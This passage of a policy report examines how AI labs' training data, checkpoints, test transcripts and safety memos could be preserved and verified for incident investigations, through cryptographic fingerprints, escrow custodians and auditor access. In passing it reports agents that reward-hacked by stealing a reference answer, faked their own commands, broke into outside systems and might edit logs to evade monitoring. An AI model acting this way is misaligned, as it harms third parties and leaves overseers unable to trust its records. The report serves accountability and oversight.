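Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, in *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, describe a closely related method for people who store files with a company they do not fully trust. The owner cuts the file into blocks and computes a tag for each one with a secret key. From time to time a checker picks some blocks at random, and the storage company returns a short answer that it can compute only if it still has those blocks. If a fraction f of the blocks is missing and the checker picks k of them, the chance of catching the company is about

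1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of a file's blocks are missing, checking 460 blocks at random will find at least one missing block about 99% of the time. The file's size has almost no effect on this number of checks. A fourteen-terabyte checkpoint split into four-megabyte blocks has 3.5 million of them, and 460 blocks total less than two gigabytes.

Small losses are harder to catch. If one block in 10,000 is missing, 460 checks have less than a 5% chance of detecting the loss. Ateniese and colleagues therefore add redundant blocks, which let the owner rebuild a few lost ones, and hide which blocks depend on which. Checks are then likely to detect any deletion too large to repair. Memos are so small that a checker could test all of them.

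The method needs some changes before an AI lab could use it on its own files. The lab would be both owner and storage company, so it would hold the secret key, and whoever holds that key can forge the answers. An outside auditor would have to make the tags, or the lab could use a hash tree over the blocks, which needs no secret key. The version that anyone can check could also expose the file, because each answer includes a weighted sum of the chosen blocks, and someone who collected enough of these sums could solve for the blocks. To prevent this, the lab would have to encrypt the file first and keep the encryption key safe, perhaps by splitting it among several people, or use a later design that disguises the sums.

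In August 2026 a proposal for "proof of retention" applied these ideas to retired AI models. A lab would register a model's fingerprint when it archived the file, then regularly post a short proof that it still held a matching copy. This was meant to give future models and the public a reason to believe that labs were keeping their old models. The proposal estimated that storing the files needed to run a model would cost about $10,000 over thirty years, including backups, and argued that the scheme was strictly safer than escrow because it never creates another copy.

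That is true of theft, but escrow is also meant to protect records from the lab that made them. If a lab deletes a model or loses it in a bankruptcy, the proofs stop, which alerts everyone to the loss but doesn't recover the model. The proposal also acknowledges that a lab could register a file full of zeros and prove for decades that it still had that file. An outside auditor would have to confirm at the start that the file was the real model.

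Anthropic's model parameters would be an easy place to start publishing fingerprints. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published on November 4, 2025, the company promised to preserve the parameters of every model it releases publicly, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. Claude Opus 3 became the first model to go through the full retirement process, on January 5, 2026, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. The promise does not mention any outside check, so people outside Anthropic cannot currently verify that it is keeping the files.

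Even with a check, the promise would not cover everything an investigator might want. It leaves out the intermediate checkpoints of a training run, and it might also leave out a research model used only in tests, like the one behind most of the July intrusion, if such a model does not count as being in significant internal use.

### Tying a checkpoint to its training data

Suppose a lab publishes fingerprints of a checkpoint and of a data manifest. An investigator can later confirm that both files are the originals, but not that the listed data produced the model. The lab might have left a collection of hacking tutorials off the manifest. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a checkpoint's fingerprint authenticates the file but gives no information about how it was made. To find that out, someone has to repeat part of the training.

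Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, introduced the idea of a proof-of-training-data. They built on earlier work called proof-of-learning, in which a developer showed that it had really done the training by letting a checker repeat parts of it. Their procedure works like this:

1. The lab hashes every item of training data, adds a random number and hashes the result to get a seed.
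2. The seed determines the model's starting parameters and the order in which the model sees the data. If the lab later changed one character in one document, the seed would give a completely different order.
3. The lab trains the model and saves checkpoints along the way.
4. A verifier receives the data, the code and the checkpoints, and tests whether each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it. Models do noticeably better for a while on text they have just trained on, so an invented checkpoint stands out.
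5. The verifier repeats the training between any suspicious pair of checkpoints and measures how close the result comes to the second one.

The second step stops a cheat from choosing or arranging false data so that it appears to lead to the finished model. When the verifier samples 1% of the data, the new tests use about 1.3% as much computing power as the original training run, plus whatever is needed to repeat segments. Choi and colleagues tried the method on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and on other models with up to a billion.

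The method catches a lab that hides a large amount of data, but it can miss a modest amount in a few segments, which would be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off. It also does not work for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards, because the data does not exist until the model produces it. That is a serious gap for an investigation like the one in July, which involved a reinforcement learning task in which an agent stole the reference answer and was rewarded for it. A lab can still fingerprint its tasks, scoring code and the logs of each attempt, but a verifier cannot use this method to confirm that nothing else went into the model.

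The verifier also has to see the lab's data and parameters, which weakens the original appeal of handing nothing over. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests doing the verification in a data centre that both sides trust. It also describes chips that would occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of the model in their memory, so that a lab could not invent checkpoints afterwards. It rates the feasibility of this as medium, with a timescale of one to five years.

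In *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), the developer publishes the root of a hash tree over its checkpoints after each pass through the data. A public source of randomness determines which segments the verifier will repeat only after the root is published, so a cheat cannot predict them. By the same formula as for missing blocks, 44 checks have a 99% chance of catching at least one fabricated segment if a tenth of the segments are fabricated, but only about a 4% chance if one in a thousand is.

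Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect fraud from statistics recorded during training, without repeating any of it. They could detect some kinds of tampering this way, but not fabricated runs that copied genuine figures. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, mainly because the verifier did a full training run for comparison. Repeating the segments took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, so that part might be practical on its own. But the models had at most 500,000 parameters, and a trillion-parameter model is two million times larger. The developer also deletes the checkpoints that nobody selects, which saves storage, but an investigator might well want one of them later.

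### Why training does not repeat exactly

Two training runs with the same data, code and settings usually produce slightly different parameters. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the answer. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A graphics chip divides a long sum among thousands of small processors, and different chips divide it differently. The resulting discrepancies grow over millions of steps.

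If a verifier repeats a segment and gets a different fingerprint, the difference proves nothing, because rounding errors alone can change the fingerprint. Choi et al. and Nguyen et al. therefore accept a result that is close enough to the lab's checkpoint. The tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for rounding errors, and a lab could hide a small change within it.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) removed the need for any tolerance. The team, at the company Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters so that every step gives exactly the same result on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Their software always adds numbers in the same order, rounds them by the same rules, draws the same random numbers and feeds in the data in an order that does not depend on the number of machines. They published the data, a checkpoint for every 100 steps and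 a fingerprint for every step. Nobody could repeat the whole run on one machine, but many volunteers could each check a few of its 80,957 steps.

This precision made training about five times as expensive as it would have been with standard software. Hashing the model at every step slowed training by a further 22%, but at the same speeds, hashing once every 100 steps would slow it by less than 0.3%. The fivefold cost is a much bigger obstacle, and a frontier developer seems very unlikely to pay it for its largest models. A cheaper compromise is to use the deterministic mode in most training software, which gives repeatable results on identical machines. The verifier would then need the same hardware, and might have to borrow it from the lab under investigation.

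Cryptographers can also prove that a computer did a calculation correctly, without anyone repeating it. According to *OVIG* (2026), such proofs still take a lot of computation and are hard to use at scale for training large models. For now, a frontier lab can easily prove that a manifest is old and unaltered, but it has no practical way to prove that the manifest is complete.

### Commitments in the invented case

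Suppose the lab in the invented case, with its three scores of 31%, 44% and 52%, had published commitments to its records in a log with outside witnesses. It published a commitment to its test plan before the first run. After each run, it published commitments to the transcript, the settings and the fingerprint of the checkpoint tested. It did the same for the memo against release and the manager's reply on the day they were sent. Four months after the release, somebody is harmed and investigators ask for the records.

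If the lab edits the third transcript to lower the score, its fingerprint will not match. If the lab hands over only two transcripts, investigators will know from the count that one is missing. They can also compare the three checkpoint fingerprints to see whether the lab tested the same model each time. If the test plan calls for reporting an average, the lab chose that method before it saw the 52%, but if the averaging rule first appears in a document from the day after the third run, the lab will need to explain the timing. Under the present rule, investigators would have only the lab's word for most of this.

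The value of the fingerprints depends on what the lab put into the log. If the scoring software had a bug, or an agent had faked its own commands as some did in July, the fingerprint would still match the faulty record. A fourth run that the lab never logged would leave no trace. The test software could log each run as it started, before anyone knew the score, so an abandoned run would appear as an entry with no result. But staff could still run the test on another machine, and no software will log a conversation in which a manager tells a colleague to drop the matter. A lab could also publish fingerprints of several versions of a memo and later reveal only the one it likes best.

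The investigators would also want to know whether the model that scored 52% was the one that caused the harm. Labs often compress a model's parameters before release to make it cheaper to run, which completely changes the fingerprint. They may also update a model without telling anyone. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) argues that investigators lack what it calls model version attestation, a verifiable, dated link between something a model did and the exact version and settings that produced it. A lab could partly provide this link by committing to a fingerprint of the compressed file and logging which file answered each request, but outsiders would still have to trust that the logs were accurate.

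An independent test of whether one language model derives from another can help a little. *The archai of palimpsestic memorization* (Potts, 2026) describes one by Kuditipudi, Huang, Zhu and colleagues. It looks for a correlation between the order of the first model's training data and the probability that the second model assigns to each piece of that data, and it works even after someone has modified the second model. If the lab had committed to its data order, it could not give the investigators a false one. But the test identifies a model's ancestry, not its exact version, so it might not distinguish the checkpoint that scored 31% from a later one that scored 52%.

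Finally, the lab may refuse to open its commitments. It might claim that the memo is privileged, fight the subpoena for a year or report that the file is lost. The published record would then strengthen the investigators' case in court. If the lab received notice of a lawsuit in March, passed a retrievability check on the memo in April and could not find it in May, it lost the memo while legally required to keep it. A judge could penalise the lab for that, but the investigators would still not know why the staff member had objected to the release, because nobody can recover a memo from its fingerprint.

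## The case for depositing the records with an outside custodian

If a custodian outside the lab held a copy of the memo, investigators could read it whatever happened to the lab's own copy. Penalties may discourage a lab from destroying a record, and fingerprints can expose the loss, but only a second copy can replace what was lost. The lab must be unable to delete that copy, so a backup in the lab's cloud account would not be enough.

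Records can disappear without anyone trying to obstruct an inquiry. A lab that runs out of money stops paying for storage and loses the staff who know where the records are. A bankruptcy trustee has to raise money for creditors and has little reason to preserve old test transcripts. A company that buys a lab may apply its own deletion schedule to the lab's files. Anthropic has promised to keep its models' parameters for at least as long as the company exists, but an investigator might need them after that. A lab can also keep its files but lose the encryption key or retire the software needed to open them. Courts can do little about most of these losses, and they can't usefully fine a company that no longer exists.

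A deposit would also save time. In its subpoena, Alabama had to ask OpenAI to identify, find and hand over the relevant documents. With an archive, investigators could start from the custodian's index on the first day and subpoena whatever was missing.

### Keeping records out of the agents' reach

AI agents now write and run much of a lab's software, including some of the software that creates, moves and deletes logs. They need broad permissions to do this, and an account that can manage a log can often change it. An agent told to free up disk space might delete transcripts that an investigator will want later, without meaning to hide anything. An agent with a reason to hide its actions could edit the evidence against it. The outside investigators of the July intrusion had to allow for this possibility when they read the agents' message board.

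*The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident* (Xiyue, 2026) lists compromised logging among the explanations to check when a model seems to have evaded monitoring. A lab with only its own logs would have to check that explanation using the same logs that may be compromised. If an outside custodian had received a copy of the logs as the events happened, investigators could compare it with the lab's version.

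The lab's systems should be able to add files to the archive, but no account inside the lab, whether used by a person or an agent, should be able to change or delete them. The lab also has to send the files quickly, because if an agent edits a log before the transfer, the archive will receive the edited version. The custodian would have to keep the lab's models away from the originals. It would probably need AI agents to read so many transcripts, as the investigators of the July intrusion did, but those agents could read copies on machines with no connection to the archive.

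### The closest existing proposals

No AI law or bill appears to require this kind of deposit, and no lab is known to make one. Several proposals come close.

Ortega (2025) proposes in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* that, before releasing a frontier model, a developer write a "national security case" arguing that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would count as an incident, and the developer would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then question the model extensively, examine some of its internals and read the relevant documents and test results. This definition of an incident is useful because it includes near misses and everyone knows it in advance. But the agency would get only what the developer still had. The scheme also covers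 only models that the public can use, so it would not have applied to the research model behind most of the July intrusion.

Xiyue's proposal, published a month after the intrusion, would have the lab preserve the evidence before anyone settled on an explanation. In the first six hours, the lab would secure its logs, record which versions of models and tests were involved, and document the full sequence of prompts and outputs. The lab would keep the originals and could write a preliminary report, but an independent evaluator with secure access to the evidence would have to be able to challenge that report. Xiyue also wants standards for preserving evidence to be agreed before any incident.

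Other proposals would bring outsiders in earlier. The FRONTIER Act, a bill described in *Congress moves at tech pace*, would require the largest developers to retain a licensed independent organisation for continuing assessment. Its threshold of $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending on AI development covers about five companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes that third parties assess the safety and security practices of leading labs. An organisation doing either job would see many of the records that investigators want, and a law could require it to keep copies.

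### What happened when stockbrokers had to let outsiders in

The closest legal precedent is Rule 17a-4 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which governs how stockbrokers keep records. From 1993, SEC staff let brokers store records on optical disks under certain conditions, and in 1997 the SEC amended the rule itself to allow electronic storage. According to the SEC's *Reporting Requirements for Brokers or Dealers Under the Securities Exchange Act* (1997), the agency wanted to ensure that its staff could still read the records if a broker had closed, refused to cooperate or indexed its disks badly.

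Brokers therefore had to use media that nobody could erase or overwrite, keep a duplicate and index both copies. They also had to find an outside party able to download the records. That party filed a written promise to help regulators get the information, and to produce a readable record itself if the broker failed to. Finally, the broker had to maintain up-to-date technical information for reading the disks, or place that information in escrow. The industry's trade association complained that the promise and the escrow were redundant. The SEC kept both so that one would back up the other.

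Under SEC Rule 17a-4(f), the outside party had a means of reaching the broker's records but did not hold them. *The Final Frontier of SEC Rule 17a-4(f)* explains that the rule was written for portable disks, which the outside party could read on its own equipment without entering the broker's systems. The arrangement became a problem when brokers moved to hard drives, because the outside party then needed access to those systems.

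Firms told the SEC that an outsider's access to brokers' records "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats", according to the Federal Register (2022). The SEC proposed replacing the outsider with a senior officer of the broker, which it expected would also reduce the risk to trade secrets. Companies that sell record-keeping services objected, including NCC Group, which argued that brokers had a clear reason to cooperate if regulators had another way to get the records.

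The SEC compromised by letting each broker choose between an executive officer and an unaffiliated outsider. A trade association had said it was unrealistic to expect a senior person to know every password and every place records might be. The SEC answered that the officer could rely on up to three specialists for details such as passwords, but should have information about every repository. The SEC also removed the option to place file formats and source code in escrow, and nobody commented on this.

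After 25 years of requiring outside access, the SEC made it optional, for reasons that AI labs would also give. Opponents of record escrow can fairly cite that decision. But the SEC was mainly concerned that an outsider could get into live systems. A lab can avoid that risk by sending the custodian copies, although the copies could still leak.

The SEC can also rely on an executive officer because it can inspect a broker's records, and a broker that refuses to cooperate may lose the registration it needs to do business. No US regulator has comparable power over an AI lab. An officer may also find it harder to know every repository at a lab than at a broker. In July, for example, OpenAI's responders at first overlooked a checkpoint.

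The rule's cost also fell on companies very different from frontier AI developers. At the end of 2021 there were 3,508 registered brokers, and 1,589 of them had total assets of less than $1 million. A requirement that is a nuisance for a firm of that size would take up a tiny share of a frontier developer's budget.

### How often escrow deposits turn out to be unusable

Nobody outside the escrow trade seems to have published a failure rate for software escrow. Iron Mountain, an escrow vendor, reported in its *Escrow verification services FAQ* that over 76% of the deposits it received for analysis were incomplete. Iron Mountain was selling the analysis, and customers may have been more likely to pay for it when they already doubted a deposit, so the rate among all deposits could be much lower.

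Independent writers are sceptical too, but they don't give a number. Mezrich's *Source Code Escrow* (2001) doubted that the arrangement was worthwhile, partly because releases were rare and agents limited their liability. *A Framework for Automated Verification in Software Escrow*, by Weigl, Binder and colleagues, repeats a claim that released material is often unusable. It also found that some agents did little more than scan a deposit for viruses.

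The best independent figures come from internet domain names. ICANN, which coordinates them, requires each registry (the operator of an ending such as .club) to deposit its registration data with an approved agent. ICANN's *Contractual Compliance New gTLD Registry Audit Report* (2022) covers 28 of these endings. For two of them, the number of domains in escrow differed from the number reported to ICANN, and for two the escrowed details differed from other records. Each type of mismatch therefore affected 7% of the endings, though with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 24%. In ICANN's *Contractual Compliance gTLD Registry Audit Report* (2026), which covers 21 endings, the only problem listed under data escrow was that two registries consistently paid their agents late.

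Domain data is much easier to escrow than an AI lab's records. Every registry deposits the same kind of table, and ICANN can compare it with the public directory and the registry's own reports. The results suggest that escrow can work routinely when someone specifies what must be deposited and checks it against another source. A custodian could do that for test transcripts and checkpoints, but it would have much less to check a memo against.

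### A complete design

The duty to deposit would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including models that a lab uses only internally. Different events would trigger different deposits.

| Event | What the lab deposits | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A training run starts | Data manifest, training tasks and environments, training code | Before the start |
| The data or tasks change | Updated manifest | 7 days |
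| Training reaches a scheduled checkpoint | Parameters and, less often, optimizer state | 7 days |
| A safety test starts | Test plan, including how the lab will report the scores | Before the first run |
| A test run ends | Transcript, settings, score and fingerprint of the checkpoint | 24 hours |
| A safety or security alert occurs | System logs, then the responders' notes and decision | Logs at once, notes within 72 hours |
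| The lab decides to release a model or use it internally | Safety case, recommendations, written objections and signed decision | Before the decision takes effect |

In the July case, the responders' notes on the June 27 alert would have reached the custodian by June 30, three weeks before OpenAI learned that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Investigators could then have seen the reasoning behind the advice that nobody needed to stop the test.

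The lab would deposit original files rather than page images, along with the software needed to open them. A checkpoint is useless without the code that runs it and the vocabulary that turns text into tokens. For each release decision, the lab would create a file containing everything the decision-makers received. Any employee could add a document to it without a manager's approval, so the objector in the hypothetical case could have deposited the memo personally. The lab would deposit papers that its lawyers consider privileged under a separate seal, for a judge to rule on later.

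**Checking the deposits.** Weigl and colleagues describe agents who rebuild a program from its deposited source code, compare it with the version the customer received or rehearse a release. A custodian of AI records could do much the same:

1. It opens every file and compares its fingerprint with the one the lab published.
2. It compares the number of transcripts with the count kept by the test software.
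3. It loads a checkpoint and repeats part of a deposited test. The parameters of a trillion-parameter model would fit on 32 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which cost about $64 an hour to rent at $2 a chip.
4. It sends the same prompts to the released product and looks for differences that compression or random variation would not explain.
5. Once a year, it gives an outside team a mock incident and sees which questions the team can answer from the archive.

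A lab would have a week to replace a faulty deposit before the custodian reported it to the regulator. The custodian could not tell from any of this whether a manager had left a conversation out.

Manifests, transcripts and decision files are small enough to keep for ten years. The custodian would keep checkpoints for five years after the lab last used the model for any purpose, so the rule would also cover research models that were never released. An open investigation would pause the retention period. The lab would pay for the whole period in advance, to avoid the late payments that some registries make to their escrow agents. SEC rules already forbid contracts that would let a record-keeping contractor withhold or delete a broker's records in a payment dispute, and the same ban should apply to the custodian.

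**Opening them.** Each release condition would give particular people access to particular records.

| Release condition | Who may read | What they may read |
|---|---|---|
| An investigating body certifies a defined incident | Its investigators and their technical experts | Records of the models involved, with checkpoints usable only on the custodian's computers |
| A court orders release | Lawyers and experts named in the order | The records named in the order |
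| A regulator finds reasonable grounds to suspect a violation | The regulator's staff | Records that bear on the suspected violation |
| The developer consents | Anyone the developer names | Whatever the developer chooses |

The defined incidents would include deaths, serious injuries and a model's unauthorised entry into someone else's computers. The July intrusion would have qualified, but until July 20 nobody knew which lab's records to open. If a custodian had held recent logs from several labs and been allowed to search them, it could have looked for the network addresses that Hugging Face recorded and told investigators only which lab's logs contained a match.

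A release condition based on bankruptcy would probably fail in the United States. Raymond explains in *Software Licenses, Source Code Escrows, and Trustee Powers* that the Bankruptcy Code generally invalidates a clause that releases a deposit because someone has filed for bankruptcy. The filing also freezes attempts to take the bankrupt company's property, which may include the deposit. Congress gave software customers some protection in 1988, but it does not cover accident investigators and victims, who have no licence. Regulators enforcing safety laws are exempt from much of the freeze, but this exemption does not help victims who sue on their own. The safest approach is for the lab to transfer ownership of the deposited copies to the custodian from the start. The custodian would then keep the records during a bankruptcy and release them only when another condition applied.

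When the two sides of an ordinary software escrow disagree about a release, the agent waits for joint instructions or an order from an arbitrator or judge, according to Iron Mountain's *The case for technology escrow*. A lab under investigation could use such a rule to delay the release of its records for months.

In this design, the developer would have five working days to raise objections with an independent adjudicator. It could argue that the release condition had not been met, that the request was too broad, that a document was privileged or that disclosure would create a specific danger. The custodian would immediately release everything not in dispute, and the adjudicator would rule on the rest within ten working days. If the harm was ongoing, investigators could read the logs and transcripts immediately, and the developer could object to their later use. A court could review the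 ruling, but an appeal would hold back only the documents it concerned.

### Who should hold the archive

Five kinds of custodian are plausible, and each has a serious weakness.

| Custodian | Independence | Competence | Funding | Exposure to subpoena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private escrow agent | Limited, because the labs are its customers | Good at storage, weak on AI | Fees from labs | High |
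| Auditor | Limited if the lab chooses and pays it | Good, because it knows the lab's tests | Audit fees | High |
| Government institute | Independent of labs but open to political pressure | Good if it already tests models | Public money, which lawmakers can cut | Courts, lawmakers and public-records requests |
| Court-supervised archive | Highest | Low without hired experts | Court budget or a levy on labs | Lowest, because a judge controls release |
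| Industry consortium | Low unless outsiders control its board | Highest | Levy on members | High |

An auditor would be the custodian most familiar with the records, but it might have approved the practices under investigation. A government institute would not depend on a lab's fees, but labs would worry that other agencies might want the models for their own purposes. Courts have long experience guarding sealed evidence, but US federal courts normally act only when there is a live dispute. An archive created before any harm would therefore need its own statute and perhaps its own tribunal.

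A subpoena could force any custodian to hand over the records, because a contract between a lab and a custodian does not bind a court. Auditors can't count on special protection, since the US Supreme Court refused in 1984 to shield an accounting firm's working papers from the tax authorities. An author suing over copyright could ask the custodian for the data manifests even if no incident had occurred, and the custodian would have less reason than the lab to resist. The author could also demand the manifests from the lab, but only if the lab still had them, so a lab that deposits its records gives up the chance to lawfully delete them before anyone sues. Congress could prevent this by allowing access to the archive only under the release conditions, but plaintiffs with good claims would then lose a source of evidence.

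Dividing the work among several bodies looks better than giving it all to one. A private agent could store the records, a government institute could check them, and a judge or special tribunal could decide when to open them. A levy set by law would fund all of this, so no lab could threaten to take its business elsewhere.

### What storage would cost

At 14 terabytes each, 200 full checkpoints of a trillion-parameter model take up 2,800 terabytes. At the archival rate of about a dollar per terabyte per month, storing them costs $2,800 a month, or $168,000 over five years. A second copy in another location would double the cost.

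Archival storage is cheap partly because retrieving a file can take a day or two. Ordinary cloud storage, which gives immediate access, costs about twenty times as much. Cloud companies have also typically charged $50 to $90 per terabyte to move data out, so extracting all 200 checkpoints would cost at least $140,000, almost as much as storing them for five years. An investigator who needed only one checkpoint would pay about $1,000.

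Training the model costs far more than storage. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token of text, and a model needs about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would therefore take 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train, just above the threshold for a frontier developer. An Nvidia H100 chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 83 million hours, or $167 million at $2 an hour. Five years of storage would add 0.1%. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they cost less to train. If a model used a tenth of them, storage would add about 1%. *Proof of retention* estimates that keeping a single finished model for thirty years would cost well under 0.1% of what it cost to train.

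A lab could avoid most of the storage cost by depositing fewer checkpoints or by leaving out the optimizer state, which investigators need only if they want to resume training.

| What the lab deposits | Size | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 200 full checkpoints | 2,800 TB | $168,000 |
| 200 checkpoints, parameters only | 400 TB | $24,000 |
| 20 full checkpoints | 280 TB | $16,800 |
| 20 checkpoints, 5 of them with optimizer state | 100 TB | $6,000 |

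The smallest option saves $162,000, which is trivial for a company that has just spent $167 million. Staff would cost the custodian much more than disks would. Ten people at $250,000 each would cost $2.5 million a year, or $500,000 per lab if five labs split it evenly.

Moving less data is a better reason to deposit fewer checkpoints. Over a connection of ten gigabits a second, 2.8 petabytes would take 26 days to send, and 100 terabytes would take 22 hours. A smaller archive would also give thieves fewer models to steal. But investigators could not date a change in the model's behaviour as precisely. If training lasted 100 days, they could narrow the change down to a 12-hour period with 200 evenly spaced checkpoints, but only to a five-day period with 20.

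## The case for continuous outside access instead of a sealed archive

A custodian who keeps an archive sealed until an incident cannot warn anyone about what is in it. In the invented case, all three test scores and the memo opposing release would have stayed sealed for the four months that people used the model. An outsider reading the lab's records as staff produced them would have seen the average of 42% in the release document and could have asked for the scores behind it. The third score was above the lab's limit, so the outsider could have objected before the release.

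Outside readers with continuous access can also notice missing records while they are easy to find. If a release decision refers to a memo the readers haven't received, they can ask for it that week, while its author still works at the lab and remembers writing it.

In the July case, an outsider could have followed up on the warning signs of May 26, more than six weeks before the break-in, or challenged the June 27 advice to let the test run continue. The outsider might have agreed with that advice, but would have had no stake in finishing the test.

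Outside access could mean giving licensed auditors a standing right to see a lab's records, or letting anyone read its research by default.

### The FRONTIER Act's verifiers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create such a right for auditors of the largest US developers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion. One co-sponsor, Erin Houchin, said in a statement released by Trahan's office that the intrusion was the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

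The bill has not become law. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action after the House referred it to two committees on the day it was introduced. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on September 17 that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. According to Targeted News Service, Trahan released a summary of an updated version on November 19 and said the full text would follow, so the details may change.

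The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require each of the largest developers to retain an independent verification organization. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would license these verifiers, who would continuously assess whether the developer was controlling catastrophic risks. The requirement covers models that a developer uses only internally, so it would have applied to the research model behind most of the July intrusion if OpenAI trained that model with more than 10^26 operations.

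The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office says verifiers would have access to unredacted records "at any time", but the bill itself gives them "timely access upon request" to records, staff and systems. A verifier therefore has to know what to ask for, and might not have known to ask about a message board that agents had improvised. Employees could alert verifiers, but *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group ARI, objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. That omission is serious because OpenAI dismissed three safety employees over information they allegedly shared with outside evaluators.

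Verifiers would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable assessment, they would have seven days to submit a further report, and the developer would have seven days to answer it. A verifier who saw an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend work on the model or its use. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

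If the bill had been in force and a verifier had concluded on June 27 that OpenAI's safeguards were no longer adequate, the verifier's report would have been due by July 4 and OpenAI's answer by July 11, the day the agents broke into Hugging Face. The verifier could have worked faster, and OpenAI might have stopped the test as soon as it heard the concern. But the verifier could not have ordered OpenAI to stop, and few people looking at that alert would have predicted 50 casualties. If the verifier had acted on the signs of May 26 instead, OpenAI's answer would have been due by June 9, a month before its agents reached the internet through the software service.

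The bill would also create a small archive outside the lab. Verifiers would have to keep their unredacted reports and the supporting materials for at least five years, and the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General could see them on request. Investigators would have a second copy of whatever a verifier had relied on, but it would not include transcripts the verifier never requested and might not include those the verifier read and thought unimportant.

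### An audit that leaves no copies

The bill also requires annual audits of a wider group of developers to check that they follow their own safety frameworks. Developers may forbid these auditors from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing material. The Illinois law, whose annual audits begin in 2028, uses nearly the same wording. If the federal bill passed, it would probably override the Illinois audits, because Trahan's office lists that law among those the bill is meant to displace.

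Suppose an auditor working under the Illinois rules reads the three transcripts from the invented case on a screen at the lab, without taking notes. She accepts the lab's explanation for reporting the average, and writes in her report only that she reviewed test transcripts. Four months later someone is harmed, and by then the lab has deleted the transcripts.

Investigators could find the auditor, because the report must list everyone who worked on the audit. US courts generally let witnesses describe a lost document, unless the side calling them destroyed it in bad faith. The auditor might remember that one score was higher than the others, but not that it was 52% or which checkpoint the lab had tested. The lab's lawyers would point out that she had nothing in writing.

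State officials might not have much more. Under the Illinois General Assembly's act, the developer sends them a redacted copy of the report and can keep the redactions even when they ask for access. The act requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which normally call for working papers, but a ban on notes and copies could leave those papers almost empty.

A simple improvement would be to let auditors record the fingerprint of every file they read. Investigators could then check whether a transcript the lab later handed over was the one the auditor had seen. If the lab had deleted the transcript, though, investigators would have only the fingerprint and the auditor's memory.

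### Research that anyone can read

Outside evaluators currently work under much more restrictive arrangements than those in the FRONTIER Act. METR recently produced a report on the risk of losing control of AI, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta taking part. The METR researcher who ran the project described its difficulties in a 2026 post on the blog Planned Obsolescence.

METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk of a model acting against its developer's intentions. It could ask whether a model reasoned in a form that people cannot read, but could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail. A friend of the researcher compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner whether any doors might be unlocked, without seeing the blueprints.

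Lawyers and communications staff at the companies reviewed the answers before METR received them. The companies could also redact what they had shared, so for months only a small group at METR could see and discuss all the evidence. For METR's first embedded red-teaming exercise, in which a tester looks for weaknesses from inside a company, that group was one employee, who kept its progress from his manager for three weeks. When METR could consult more people about the report, they raised many points the small group had not considered.

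The researcher would prefer "total research transparency", an idea from Plan A. Plan A is a proposal by the forecasting group AI Futures Project for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI jointly. Anyone could see almost everything a lab's researchers see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. The labs would protect customers' data, and nobody, including the labs' own researchers, could directly view a model's parameters.

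If outsiders had continuous access, they would not have to guess which information would matter later. Regulators could also write simpler rules, because researchers at rival labs would see a company violating the spirit of a rule and could object immediately. A company would find it harder to train a model to be secretly loyal to someone.

Total transparency would also preserve much of the evidence that escrow is meant to protect, because a lab could not erase training code that thousands of people had already copied. It would probably preserve less of the lab's deliberations. In the invented case, outsiders might see the memo if the lab had circulated it among researchers, but not a private reply from the manager.

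The METR researcher concedes that the idea is "a very tall order" because companies would lose extremely valuable trade secrets and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. The researcher expects a more limited system based on outside audits, which METR is trying to develop.

Openness could also spread dangerous capabilities. Criminals would learn how to break into computer systems from transcripts of successful attacks in a test like ExploitGym. Keeping the parameters secret would help only partly, because anyone with enough chips could use the published code and results to build a similar model. Plan A would regulate computing power too, but a lab that opened its research without such an agreement would have no control over who used it. Publication also can't be undone once people have downloaded the files, whereas a regulator can end an auditor's access.

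### What fully open projects publish

Some projects already publish most of their research. The Allen Institute for AI releases its OLMo models with their training data, code and many intermediate checkpoints. At Marin, a project that began at Stanford University, researchers also post their experiment plans and hypotheses on GitHub, where others can comment, and anyone can follow the training runs as they happen. Marin's write-ups describe sudden jumps in a model's error and other problems that a company would normally keep private.

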